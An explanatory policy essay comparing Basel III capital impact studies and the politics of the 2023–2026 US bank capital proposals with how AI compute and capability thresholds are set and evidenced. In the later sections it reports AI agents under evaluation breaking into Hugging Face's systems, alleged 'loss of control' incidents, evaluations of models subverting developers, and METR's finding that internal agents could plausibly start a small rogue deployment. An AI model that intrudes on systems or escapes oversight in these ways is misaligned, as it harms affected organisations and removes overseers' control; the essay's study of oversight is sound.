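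In July 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC proposed rules to implement the last part of Basel III. The agencies estimated that the rules would raise the affected companies' capital requirements by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Other press reports say about 20%, probably because the increase was larger for the biggest banks. The law firm Debevoise (2026) described the response as "significant backlash". Banks complained, among other things, that the supporting data were inadequate or unavailable to the public.

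The agencies then collected better data through what they called a Special Data Collection. Banks calculated their exposures under the 2023 proposal, using their balance sheets of 30 June 2023. This was in effect a quantitative impact study, run by national authorities for a national rule. According to the Federal Reserve, 32 banks supplied substantially complete figures between 2023 and 2024. They held about 96% of the assets of all US bank holding companies with more than $100bn in assets.

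The 2023 proposal never became a rule. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the banks got Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider, which stretched the process into the Trump administration. A softer plan in 2024 would have raised requirements for G-SIBs by 9%. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 proposal as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, stepped down from that post in early 2025, and Michelle Bowman later succeeded him.

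In March 2026 the agencies proposed a revised Basel III rule for the largest banks, new standard risk weights for the others, and a recalculated surcharge for G-SIBs. The Federal Reserve (2026) expected overall capital to "modestly decrease". Asharq Al-Awsat put the cut for large banks at about 4.8%.

The agencies used the Special Data Collection for all three proposals. Banks had prepared the figures to test a large increase in capital, and less than three years after that proposal the agencies used the same figures to estimate the effect of a cut. This reuse wasn't improper, since the returns describe what banks own and the agencies adjusted them for the new weights and for growth since 2023. But the agencies' shift from wanting 16% more capital to wanting slightly less than before didn't come from the data. It came from different officials with a different view of how much capital banks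 should hold, and from the lobbying in between.

### What the totals allowed commenters to do

The agencies published the aggregate figures with the proposals, and commenters had until 18 June 2026 to use them. The release follows the template the banks filled in, so a reader can look up, for example, the banks' combined total for a given type of exposure. The agencies withheld some cells, and the number of banks behind each of the others ranges from 4 to 32, so a reader can't safely compare one cell with another.

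Nobody could reproduce the agencies' estimates from this release alone. It contains the 2023 figures without the later adjustments for growth, and its total includes estimates the agencies made to fill gaps. The Basel III proposal describes these methods at length. An outsider could therefore judge whether the method was sensible and the inputs looked plausible, but could not rerun the calculation for each bank.

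Five business groups led by the Bank Policy Institute (2026), which represents large banks, wrote that they appreciated the detailed explanations and impact analysis in the proposal, because these had helped them to evaluate it. They did not have to rely on the official figures, however. The eight American G-SIBs had given them data for a study of their own, on balance sheets from the end of 2025:

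| Rules applied to the eight banks | CET1 required | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | $808bn | |
| Proposed Basel III rule | $832bn | +2.9% |
| The same, with the proposed surcharge | $804bn | −0.5% |
| The same, with the proposed stress test | $786bn | −2.7% |
| International Basel standards | $619bn | −23.4% |

The agencies had estimated that the Basel III proposal alone would raise requirements by 1.4%, half the industry's figure. On the industry's base of $808bn, the difference is about $13bn of capital. Part of the difference may arise because the industry used recent balance sheets, while the agencies projected 2023 figures forward to mid-2025. The two samples may also differ slightly. Neither side has published the figures for each bank, so a member of Congress who wanted to know which estimate was better would have to trust one of them.

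The industry groups called their 2.9% a lower bound because they could not estimate the effect of a wider definition of lending commitments. The agencies wanted the definition to include arrangements that do not oblige the bank to lend. Banks now hold no capital against credit lines that they can cancel at any time, such as those on credit cards. According to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), the new rule would count 10% of the unused amount. The regulators argue that a bank might not cancel its customers' credit in a crisis.

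The groups objected that a bank could not tell which arrangements the rule included. If a bank has $50bn of clearly defined card lines, the rule adds $5bn to its exposures. If it also has looser understandings with companies, which could total anything from $10bn to $200bn depending on how one reads the definition, the rule adds another $1bn to $20bn. The Bank Policy Institute called the effect "unassessable". It had an interest in saying so, but the problem is real. Better access to data would not solve it, because no impact study can measure a rule until regulators have decided what it covers.

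#### An old calibration that nobody reran

The proposed charge for operational risk applies a coefficient of 12% to the first $1bn of a measure of business volume, 15% to the part between $1bn and $30bn, and 18% to the part above that. The Bank Policy Institute pointed out that these coefficients appear to reflect analyses the Basel Committee made in 2014 and 2016, and that the American agencies had not revalidated them. A uniform 12% would cut the eight banks' risk-weighted assets by $272bn, or about 3.5%.

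This is a fair complaint about reusing one rule's calibration in another. The Committee's members studied confidential figures, agreed on three percentages and wrote them into an international standard. Ten years later, agencies in another rule-making process proposed the same percentages, and the public could not test whether they were still appropriate.

The groups' own test also has weaknesses. They took loss records from ORX, an association through which banks pool data on operational losses, and found that losses in 2008, the worst year, came to 15.5% of the banks' revenue. The proposal and the stress test together would require capital of 20.9%. But 15.5% is a combined figure for eight banks, so some of them must have lost a larger share. The public would also have to accept one private set of data as a check on another.

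#### Banks object to secrecy too

In December 2024, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and four other groups sued the Federal Reserve over its annual stress tests, which help set each large bank's capital requirement but use a method the banks could not see. *Banking groups sue Fed over stress tests* (The Star, 2024) reports that the groups accepted stress testing but complained that the Federal Reserve designed the criteria in secret, with "vacillating and unexplained" results.

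The bank groups that sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests largely got what they wanted. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 3 December the groups told the court they were dropping the case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). Openness has a drawback in stress tests that it does not have in an impact study, because a bank that knows the scenario in advance can arrange its business to pass.

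#### Where the rules stand

On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the board to vote on the final Basel rules before the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Portfolio reported that bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text.

### Partial substitutes for an independent check

Industry studies are the quickest alternative to official figures. Three associations, ISDA, SIFMA and the Institute of International Finance, did one with the eight G-SIBs, according to Findknowdo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal*. They used it to argue that the proposed treatment of trading, derivatives and securities financing would require more capital than the risks justified. Such studies can reveal a mistake in the regulators' arithmetic or a badly drafted definition. They are a poor check on the data, because the same banks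 supply the figures to both sides and an association can publish only the results that help its case.

Economists at central banks can work with the banks' confidential returns. Naylor, Corrias and Welz used them to find evidence that banks shrink before the year-end, a result that the banks disliked and no outsider could have produced. Such research is probably the best available substitute for outside checking, but the researchers' employers also write the rules, and other economists can't repeat the work without the same access. The Committee could let outsiders submit their own calculations, run these on the returns, and release only the results after checking that they don't expose any bank. Its small Secretariat would have to do this work.

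The public can check the questions in the blank questionnaires and follow the averages on the dashboards. Once a country has adopted a rule, anyone can also compare the risk-weighted assets in a bank's Pillar 3 report with the average impact the Committee predicted, although the bank may have changed its business by then.

The Committee also organises peer reviews, in which officials from other countries compare a member's rules with the Basel standards and publish a grade. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, which shows that members are willing to criticise each other publicly. But the reviewers do not check whether the numbers in the Basel standards were right.

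### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Confidential data make accusations of capture easy to believe, because regulators and banks discuss figures that nobody else can see.

Daniel Tarullo made a careful version of the argument in *Banking on Basel* (2008), shortly before he joined the Federal Reserve's board. He argued that the Committee had committed to basing capital requirements on banks' internal models without good evidence that this would work, and without seriously comparing it with the alternatives. The Committee developed the details in a long technical exchange with large banks. Supervisors who spend years on a formula with the banks' risk managers may come to share their assumptions without any bad faith. Tarullo preferred simpler tools such as a leverage ratio, which an outsider can also estimate from a bank's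 published accounts.

In *From Failure to Failure* (2012), the political scientist Ranjit Lall argued that large international banks shaped Basel II because they reached the regulators first. Through the Institute of International Finance, they knew what the Committee was planning and could influence it before smaller banks and banks in developing countries had organised. By the time those banks commented, the main choices were hard to reverse. In his account, the same advantage then weakened Basel III.

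Some of the Committee's decisions fit this account. In 2006 it left the scaling factor at 1.06 although QIS 5 showed large banks' requirements falling below the target. In 2013 it cut the outflow rates for company deposits without publishing the evidence. But the impact studies did not always help the large banks, as the 2004 American study led the US agencies to add safeguards.

The dispute over the 2026 proposals has revived the charge. In April, *Fed’s Bowman Cautions Wall Street CEOs Against Capital Gripes* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Bowman had met the heads of large banks privately during the consultation and urged them to support the proposals and stop asking for exceptions. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sued her and the Federal Reserve in September. The group considers such contacts a breach of the Administrative Procedure Act (Price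 and Schroeder, 2026, *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*). The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

The lawsuits also show that the two sides have different ways to argue their cases. The banks' associations disputed the agencies' estimate with their own estimate. Better Markets has no data from any bank, and its lawsuit concerns who met with whom.

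### The replies

Requirements rose a great deal despite the banks' objections, which counts against Lall's claim of capture. In 2010 the members replaced a 2% minimum for common equity with 7%, including the buffer, even though they knew how far short many large banks fell. An industry in control of its regulator would not have chosen that. Lall could answer that the figure would have been higher without lobbying, and the economic studies of the time do support a higher one. But if every requirement below the ideal is treated as evidence of capture, no outcome could count against the claim.

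National regulators have also gone beyond the international minimum. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported in December that six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method. According to industry figures, the eight US G-SIBs must hold about 30% more CET1 than the Basel standards would require. The banks call this unfair and have good reason to make the gap look large, but such a gap would be odd if they had captured their regulator.

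Banks also disagree with each other about the rules. The American surcharge depends partly on a bank's short-term borrowing from other firms and investors, divided by its RWA. The Federal Reserve proposed to stop dividing by RWA. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported this, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns. Suppose one bank has $300bn of such borrowing and RWA of $1,500bn, and another has $150bn and $500bn. The first bank scores 20% and the second 30% with the division, but without it the first bank's score is twice the second's. When banks disagree, each has a reason to expose weak points in the other's case, and the regulator receives more than one set of numbers.

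The Federal Reserve has also refused the banks' request in this round to recalibrate the surcharge in line with economic growth, which would have lowered it further. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Bowman told Congress in June that her version was a compromise, because the industry's would have cut requirements to levels that made some people uncomfortable. Two governors appointed by Democratic presidents voted for the proposals in March, and Barr voted against them.

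This evidence rules out the claim that banks simply dictate the rules. It is compatible with a weaker claim, that regulators tighten the rules after a crisis and then, over the years, make concessions to the people who keep bringing them data. The move from a 16% increase to a small cut looks much like that. Bowman and her supporters would say that the 2023 proposal was excessive and that they corrected it. The totals for 32 banks can't show which account is right.

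## What evidence do AI thresholds rest on now?

AI thresholds rest mostly on public estimates and on tests that developers run on their own models. Legislators chose the compute thresholds, and each developer chose its own capability thresholds. Nobody appears to have done anything like a quantitative impact study for either kind, in which the main developers would work out beforehand which of their models a proposed threshold would cover and what it would cost them. Someone who doubts a Basel number can at least consult the banks' published totals, but nobody has published such totals for AI.

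### A number of operations

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which certain rules apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act start at 10²⁶, ten times as many.

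A common approximation for the main phase of training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Three invented models fall on different sides of the two lines:

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100bn | 15trn | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 400bn | 15trn | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
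| 1trn | 20trn | 12 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the European Commission said the 10²⁵ threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The negotiators thus based the threshold on existing models rather than a measured level of danger. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so the public justification for the threshold depended on outside estimates. The Commission published its impact assessment for the Act in 2021, before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models, so it could not have estimated the threshold's effect.

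The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it as a reporting trigger until the Commerce Department could set a better one. The order did not explain the number. It probably exceeded the compute used to train any model then known, so it would apply only to the next generation. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the states kept the number.

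Both numbers become less reliable measures of capability as training methods improve, which is why Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, calls fixed compute figures "a weakening proxy for capability." If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with 0.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the EU line. The Commission can change the number or designate a model that falls below it, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

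For a treaty on extreme risks, Stauffacher proposes a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, together with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. He compares this to how supervisors identify G-SIBs, which combines numbers with judgement. The designs are similar, but his rests on much less evidence. Supervisors score banks on checked figures, whereas Stauffacher does not estimate how many models his threshold would cover. The top of his range is ten times the bottom, so the choice of a threshold within it could easily determine whether several models are covered or none.

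### Levels that developers set for themselves

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

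Anthropic has used a similar scale of AI Safety Levels. One threshold in its 2025 policy concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the corresponding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic had not established that it had. Applying the safeguards was cautious, but a model below the threshold could have produced the same result if it had become too capable for the tests to rule out the risk, and an outsider could not have told the two cases apart.

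The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed these thresholds. It adds that developers still define the thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification. This is as if Bank A chose its own minimum ratio and risk weights and then assessed its own compliance.

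Developers had reasons to set thresholds first. They understand their models better than any legislature does, and they could write a threshold in months, while a law would have taken years. Both companies have also revised the frameworks they first published in 2023, without needing anyone's consent. Neither has published an estimate of how many models, its own or its competitors', a new definition would affect. The companies may have such estimates internally, since a threshold that delays a product costs them money.

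### What only the developers know

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training. They also promised to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, the information they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what this could include: the dates of the training run, the expected compute, the training data, the expected capabilities, the location of the computers, security measures, and the people who will test the model. He argues that reporting would add little work, because a company planning a training run must already have all of this information.

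More evidence accumulates once the model exists:

| Evidence | What it would tell someone setting a threshold | What outsiders usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Which models a compute threshold covers | Estimates by other researchers |
| Full evaluation results | How close a model came to a capability threshold | Selected scores and a conclusion |
| Incident logs | How often models do harm or escape control | Cases that the developer, a victim or a court makes public |
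| Usage data | What people actually do with a capability | Occasional anonymised totals |
| Safeguard tests | Whether a model above the threshold can be released safely | A summary, with few of the attacks that worked |

Incident logs may be the least visible of these. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI and called this one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number yet, and a different definition of an incident might make it much lower or higher. A regulator that wanted to know how often such incidents happen would need logs from several developers, all based on the same definition.

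Usage data have a similar problem. Developers can publish anonymised totals, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Developers may also lack usage data for models that anyone can download, because people run these models on their own computers.

#### What system cards leave out

The main public record of a model's tests is its system card, a report the developer publishes with the model. System cards can run to hundreds of pages, but the developer decides what to include. They generally omit the training compute and most of the raw transcripts, and a reader can't tell how many unreported tests the developer ran.

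Unreported details can change what a score means. If a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). A developer could report either figure as the model's result. The second matters more for an attacker who can keep trying, but readers can't calculate it from the first unless they know the number of attempts.

Some omissions are sensible. Publishing the questions in a bioweapons test could help the wrong people, and future models might learn the answers from them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says test designers increasingly keep their questions private to stop models from learning the answers. A supervisor bound to secrecy could still read the questions, much as bank supervisors read confidential loan files.

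#### Figures that check each other

Belfield points out that several of the confidential figures should agree. Take the largest model in the table of invented models, with 1trn parameters and 20trn tokens. The approximation gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the developer also reports that it trained the model for 70 days on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of that speed:

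50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 70 days × 86,400 seconds = 1.2 × 10²⁶

The two results match. If the developer had reported 30 days, the second result would be only 0.5 × 10²⁶, and an official could ask about the difference. Like the automatic tests in the Basel workbook, this check would not catch false figures that are consistent with each other. It also works only for someone who has all the figures, and Belfield accepts that companies regard many of them as commercially sensitive.

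Belfield suggests that a company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details of how it protects the model only to its home government. Competition law is another reason to send figures to a government, because rivals who privately exchange costs and release dates may break it. He sees no such problem if companies publish the figures or give them to officials.

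### What governments receive

The oldest channel is an agreement between a developer and a national institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute, so confidential evidence has been shared between countries at least once.

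AI companies' early cooperation with government testing was uneven. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, wrote that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had honoured a 2023 pledge to let the British institute test models before release, but that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had. She also found it unclear how much information the companies would share under the American agreement. Under a later, looser arrangement, developers could have Scale AI test their models and then choose whether the US institute saw the results, according to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

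AI developers take part voluntarily, as banks do in the Basel impact studies, but an institute with access to a model can run its own tests on it, whereas the Basel Secretariat cannot test a bank's loans. The institute still has to ask the developer separately for its incident log, usage data and earlier test results, because the model does not contain them. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

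Legal disclosure duties are starting to fill this gap in the evidence. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can demand documents and further information, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that refuse or mislead it. These powers give it the strongest claim of any authority to the missing figures, at least for models on the European market.

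California's law has a reporting channel more like Basel's. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office keeps the reports confidential and, from 2027, must publish an anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents each year. Because there are so few large developers, the office may struggle to keep them anonymous.

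Australia is preparing its own incident-reporting duty. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) says the government wants companies to report incidents with rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. OpenAI had just apologised to Australia for unauthorised access to its systems and for reporting it late.

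Each of these authorities asks its own questions, so an incident could count in California but not in Australia, and no secretariat combines the answers. The duties also begin only after a legislature has fixed the threshold, so the answers can help revise it but were not available when it was chosen.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

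OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that the four organisations may see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, test data and monitoring systems. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

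Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those made public. A team of six will spend four months on four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the claims in full.

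Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers of the final report might therefore learn that evidence exists, and roughly what it concerns, without seeing it.

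Critics say this is much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

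The critics are right about the promise, but even the narrower version gives outsiders evidence they did not have before. The main limit for anyone who sets thresholds is that the results will not be comparable, because the four organisations study different questions at one company and evaluators at Anthropic may study others. These outside evaluators could discover that a developer's claim about a model is false. To choose a threshold, an official would also need the same measurement from every developer, including those that admit no outside evaluators.

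### Scientific bodies without the data

Two international bodies summarise the evidence for governments. The first produces the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. According to the report, developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Its advisers come from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and its rules call for openness and transparency, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The body reviews existing research and has no known access to developers' confidential data. Its rules would also make such data awkward to use, because readers could not check the data themselves.

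The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its first, was released on 1 July 2026. It warns that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Two of the questions on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions bear directly on thresholds. AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but the panel finds the extent of the risk poorly understood. It also has little evidence that existing rules and commitments work.

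The panel doesn't appear to have had confidential company data either. Its chart of progress, for example, uses public benchmark scores collected by the research group Epoch AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them without explaining how it corrects for this. The objection is fair, and the panel could have explained its corrections, but it had few alternatives to these figures.

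Its later work has done little to change this. In September it published a brief on the Hugging Face breach, comparing it with wider research on agents that pursue their own goals. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio saying that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". A November brief covered the skills and resources countries need to benefit from AI, according to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's innovation network (UNIN).

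Stauffacher would have this panel review his treaty threshold at fixed intervals. Its members serve in a personal capacity and cannot compel a company to answer, whereas most of the Basel Committee's members already supervise the banks whose data they use. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an advisory council of large and small companies to keep the panel informed about new risks. Such a council could tell the panel what developers think of a threshold, but the panel would still need the developers' figures to work out which models the threshold covers.

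## How could a confidential impact study inform AI thresholds?

Officials setting an AI threshold could ask the main developers, in confidence, which of their models each proposed threshold would cover and how much compliance would cost. The answers would replace much of the guesswork behind figures such as 10²⁶ operations. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and with so few developers, it would be hard to publish the results without revealing individual companies' answers. Several people have suggested applying ideas from bank regulation to AI, but none of them appears to have proposed a study of this kind.

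### Who has looked to Basel for AI

The best-known suggestion came from Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain. In January 2024 he told the Financial Times that countries could not solve the problems of AI without a common international agreement. According to *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024), Hernández de Cos thought other fields could to some extent build on the way countries coordinate on financial stability. He said AI could change the course of history, "not necessarily for the good", if it was badly managed.

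He did not propose a mechanism. Three months later, in *Managing AI in banking*, Hernández de Cos (2024) called on supervisors to cooperate, but that speech was about banks' use of AI, not the companies that develop it.

The business site Verdict collected reactions to his January remarks. Suneet Muru, an analyst at GlobalData, thought the comparison might be a poor fit, because financial regulators mainly protect an existing system from shocks. Luke Budka of the consultancy Definition pointed out that people already run downloadable models on their own computers, and he expected no global consensus. Downloadable models limit what an impact study could measure, because a developer can report how it trained such a model but not what people later do with it.

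The most detailed proposal is by Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, and covers models that developers use internally. Mehta worries that developers share weaknesses. A trick that defeats the safeguards of one company's model may work on the others' models too, and no company can see that pattern alone. The paper translates six parts of Basel III and related bank rules:

| Bank regulation | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
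|---|---|
| Capital requirements based on RWA | More testing, audits and isolation for riskier systems |
| Extra requirements for G-SIBs | A stricter tier for systemically important developers |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
| Pillar 3 disclosure | Mandatory publication of compute use, test results and incident counts |
| Living wills, which plan for a bank's failure | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
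| Technical staff at central banks | A government unit that can check developers' claims |

The counterpart to RWA is "effective compute-at-risk":

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and rated 0.5 on each factor scores 1 × 10²⁶. If an assessor rates its autonomy at 0.7 instead, the score is 40% higher. Mehta expects developers to choose favourable factors, as banks choose favourable assumptions for their risk models. The remedy is to assign the factors from a standard table, which would serve the same purpose as the output floor, and to publish both the standard score and the developer's own.

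Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that would calibrate the controls with simulated incidents and settle the factors through work at a single developer. The pilot would test the measures, but it would not have several developers calculate how alternative thresholds would affect them.

Most other recent proposals copy a different financial institution, FINRA, a private body funded by American brokers that writes and enforces rules for them under government supervision. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, traces the idea from his own proposal in April 2026 to a Google policy paper in June and an essay in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In September, OpenAI said the biggest AI companies were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

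FINRA enforces rules on firms, whereas the Basel Committee agrees on numbers and leaves enforcement to its members. The FINRA plans therefore deal more with boards, funding and testing than with how to choose a threshold. Thomas would start with models trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, which he says only "a handful" on the market exceed. An impact study could count those models and estimate the cost of regulating them. He also warns that large developers would have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves, which is a good reason to collect figures from smaller developers too.

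In *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators*, Bennett (2026) recommends that online platform regulators use the Basel Committee as a model for coordinating their supervision of companies like xAI. This doesn't require an impact study either.

### A first exercise with four developers

The nearest precedent used a procedure similar to an impact study, though it did not test a threshold. METR, one of the groups that now assess OpenAI from the inside, asked whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust.

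Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 at each company. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that they had no right to veto.

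Like the Basel studies, METR's exercise had a common reporting period, private returns and a public summary. Some of its other terms would not work in a study of thresholds. METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the release of its information. In a study that counts how many developers a threshold would cover, a silent withdrawal would change the count without readers knowing. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but the purpose of a threshold is to separate some developers from others.

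METR acknowledges that these terms exist because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to the main assessment. It recommends clearer disclosure standards for future rounds and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

### Candidate thresholds and a common form

Nobody has published the design below. It is a construction that combines the Basel procedure with parts of the proposals above, and the six developers and all their figures are imaginary. The steps are:

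1. Officials from the participating countries choose several candidate thresholds.
2. They agree on a common form, with definitions.
3. Each developer sends its form to the AI institute of its home country.
4. The institutes run the same tests on each developer's strongest model.
5. They calculate which models each candidate would catch, and at what cost.
6. A small secretariat pools the results and publishes what it safely can.
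7. Governments adopt a provisional threshold and repeat the study before they make it final.

In this example, the officials want to impose the same duties whichever threshold they choose: outside testing, better protection against theft, and incident reports. They compare three candidates:

- **Compute:** the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
- **Capability:** the model solves at least 50% of a shared set of hacking tasks.
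- **Either:** the model meets one or both of these conditions.

Officials can compare the consequences of each choice if the study tests several candidate thresholds. Developers would mostly respond to a single proposal by arguing for or against it.

The form would take most of its fields from Belfield's list of what companies could report before training. It would add a field for the yearly cost of the new duties beyond what the developer already spends. Because Belfield's fields describe training runs that have not begun, the form, unlike a Basel study, could also cover models planned for the next year.

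Here are the six imaginary returns, with the test scores that the institutes would add later:

| Developer | Training compute (10²⁶ operations) | Hacking tasks solved | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.0 | 72% | $40m |
| Q | 4.0 | 65% | $60m |
| R | 2.5 | 48% | $30m |
| S | 1.2 | 35% | $25m |
| T | 0.8 | 58% | $50m |
| U | 0.3 | 22% | $15m |

Even the compute column depends on definitions. Suppose that S used 0.3 × 10²⁶ of its operations for reinforcement learning after the main training phase. If that phase is not counted, S reports 0.9 × 10²⁶ and falls below the threshold. Honest companies could disagree about whether "training compute" includes it. The form should ask for the compute used in each phase separately, so that officials can see whether the definition changes who is above the threshold.

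### National institutes as the channel

Each developer would deal only with its own country's AI safety institute, just as each bank deals with its own supervisor. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes are well placed to help set international standards because they have technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries and the standing of a government body.

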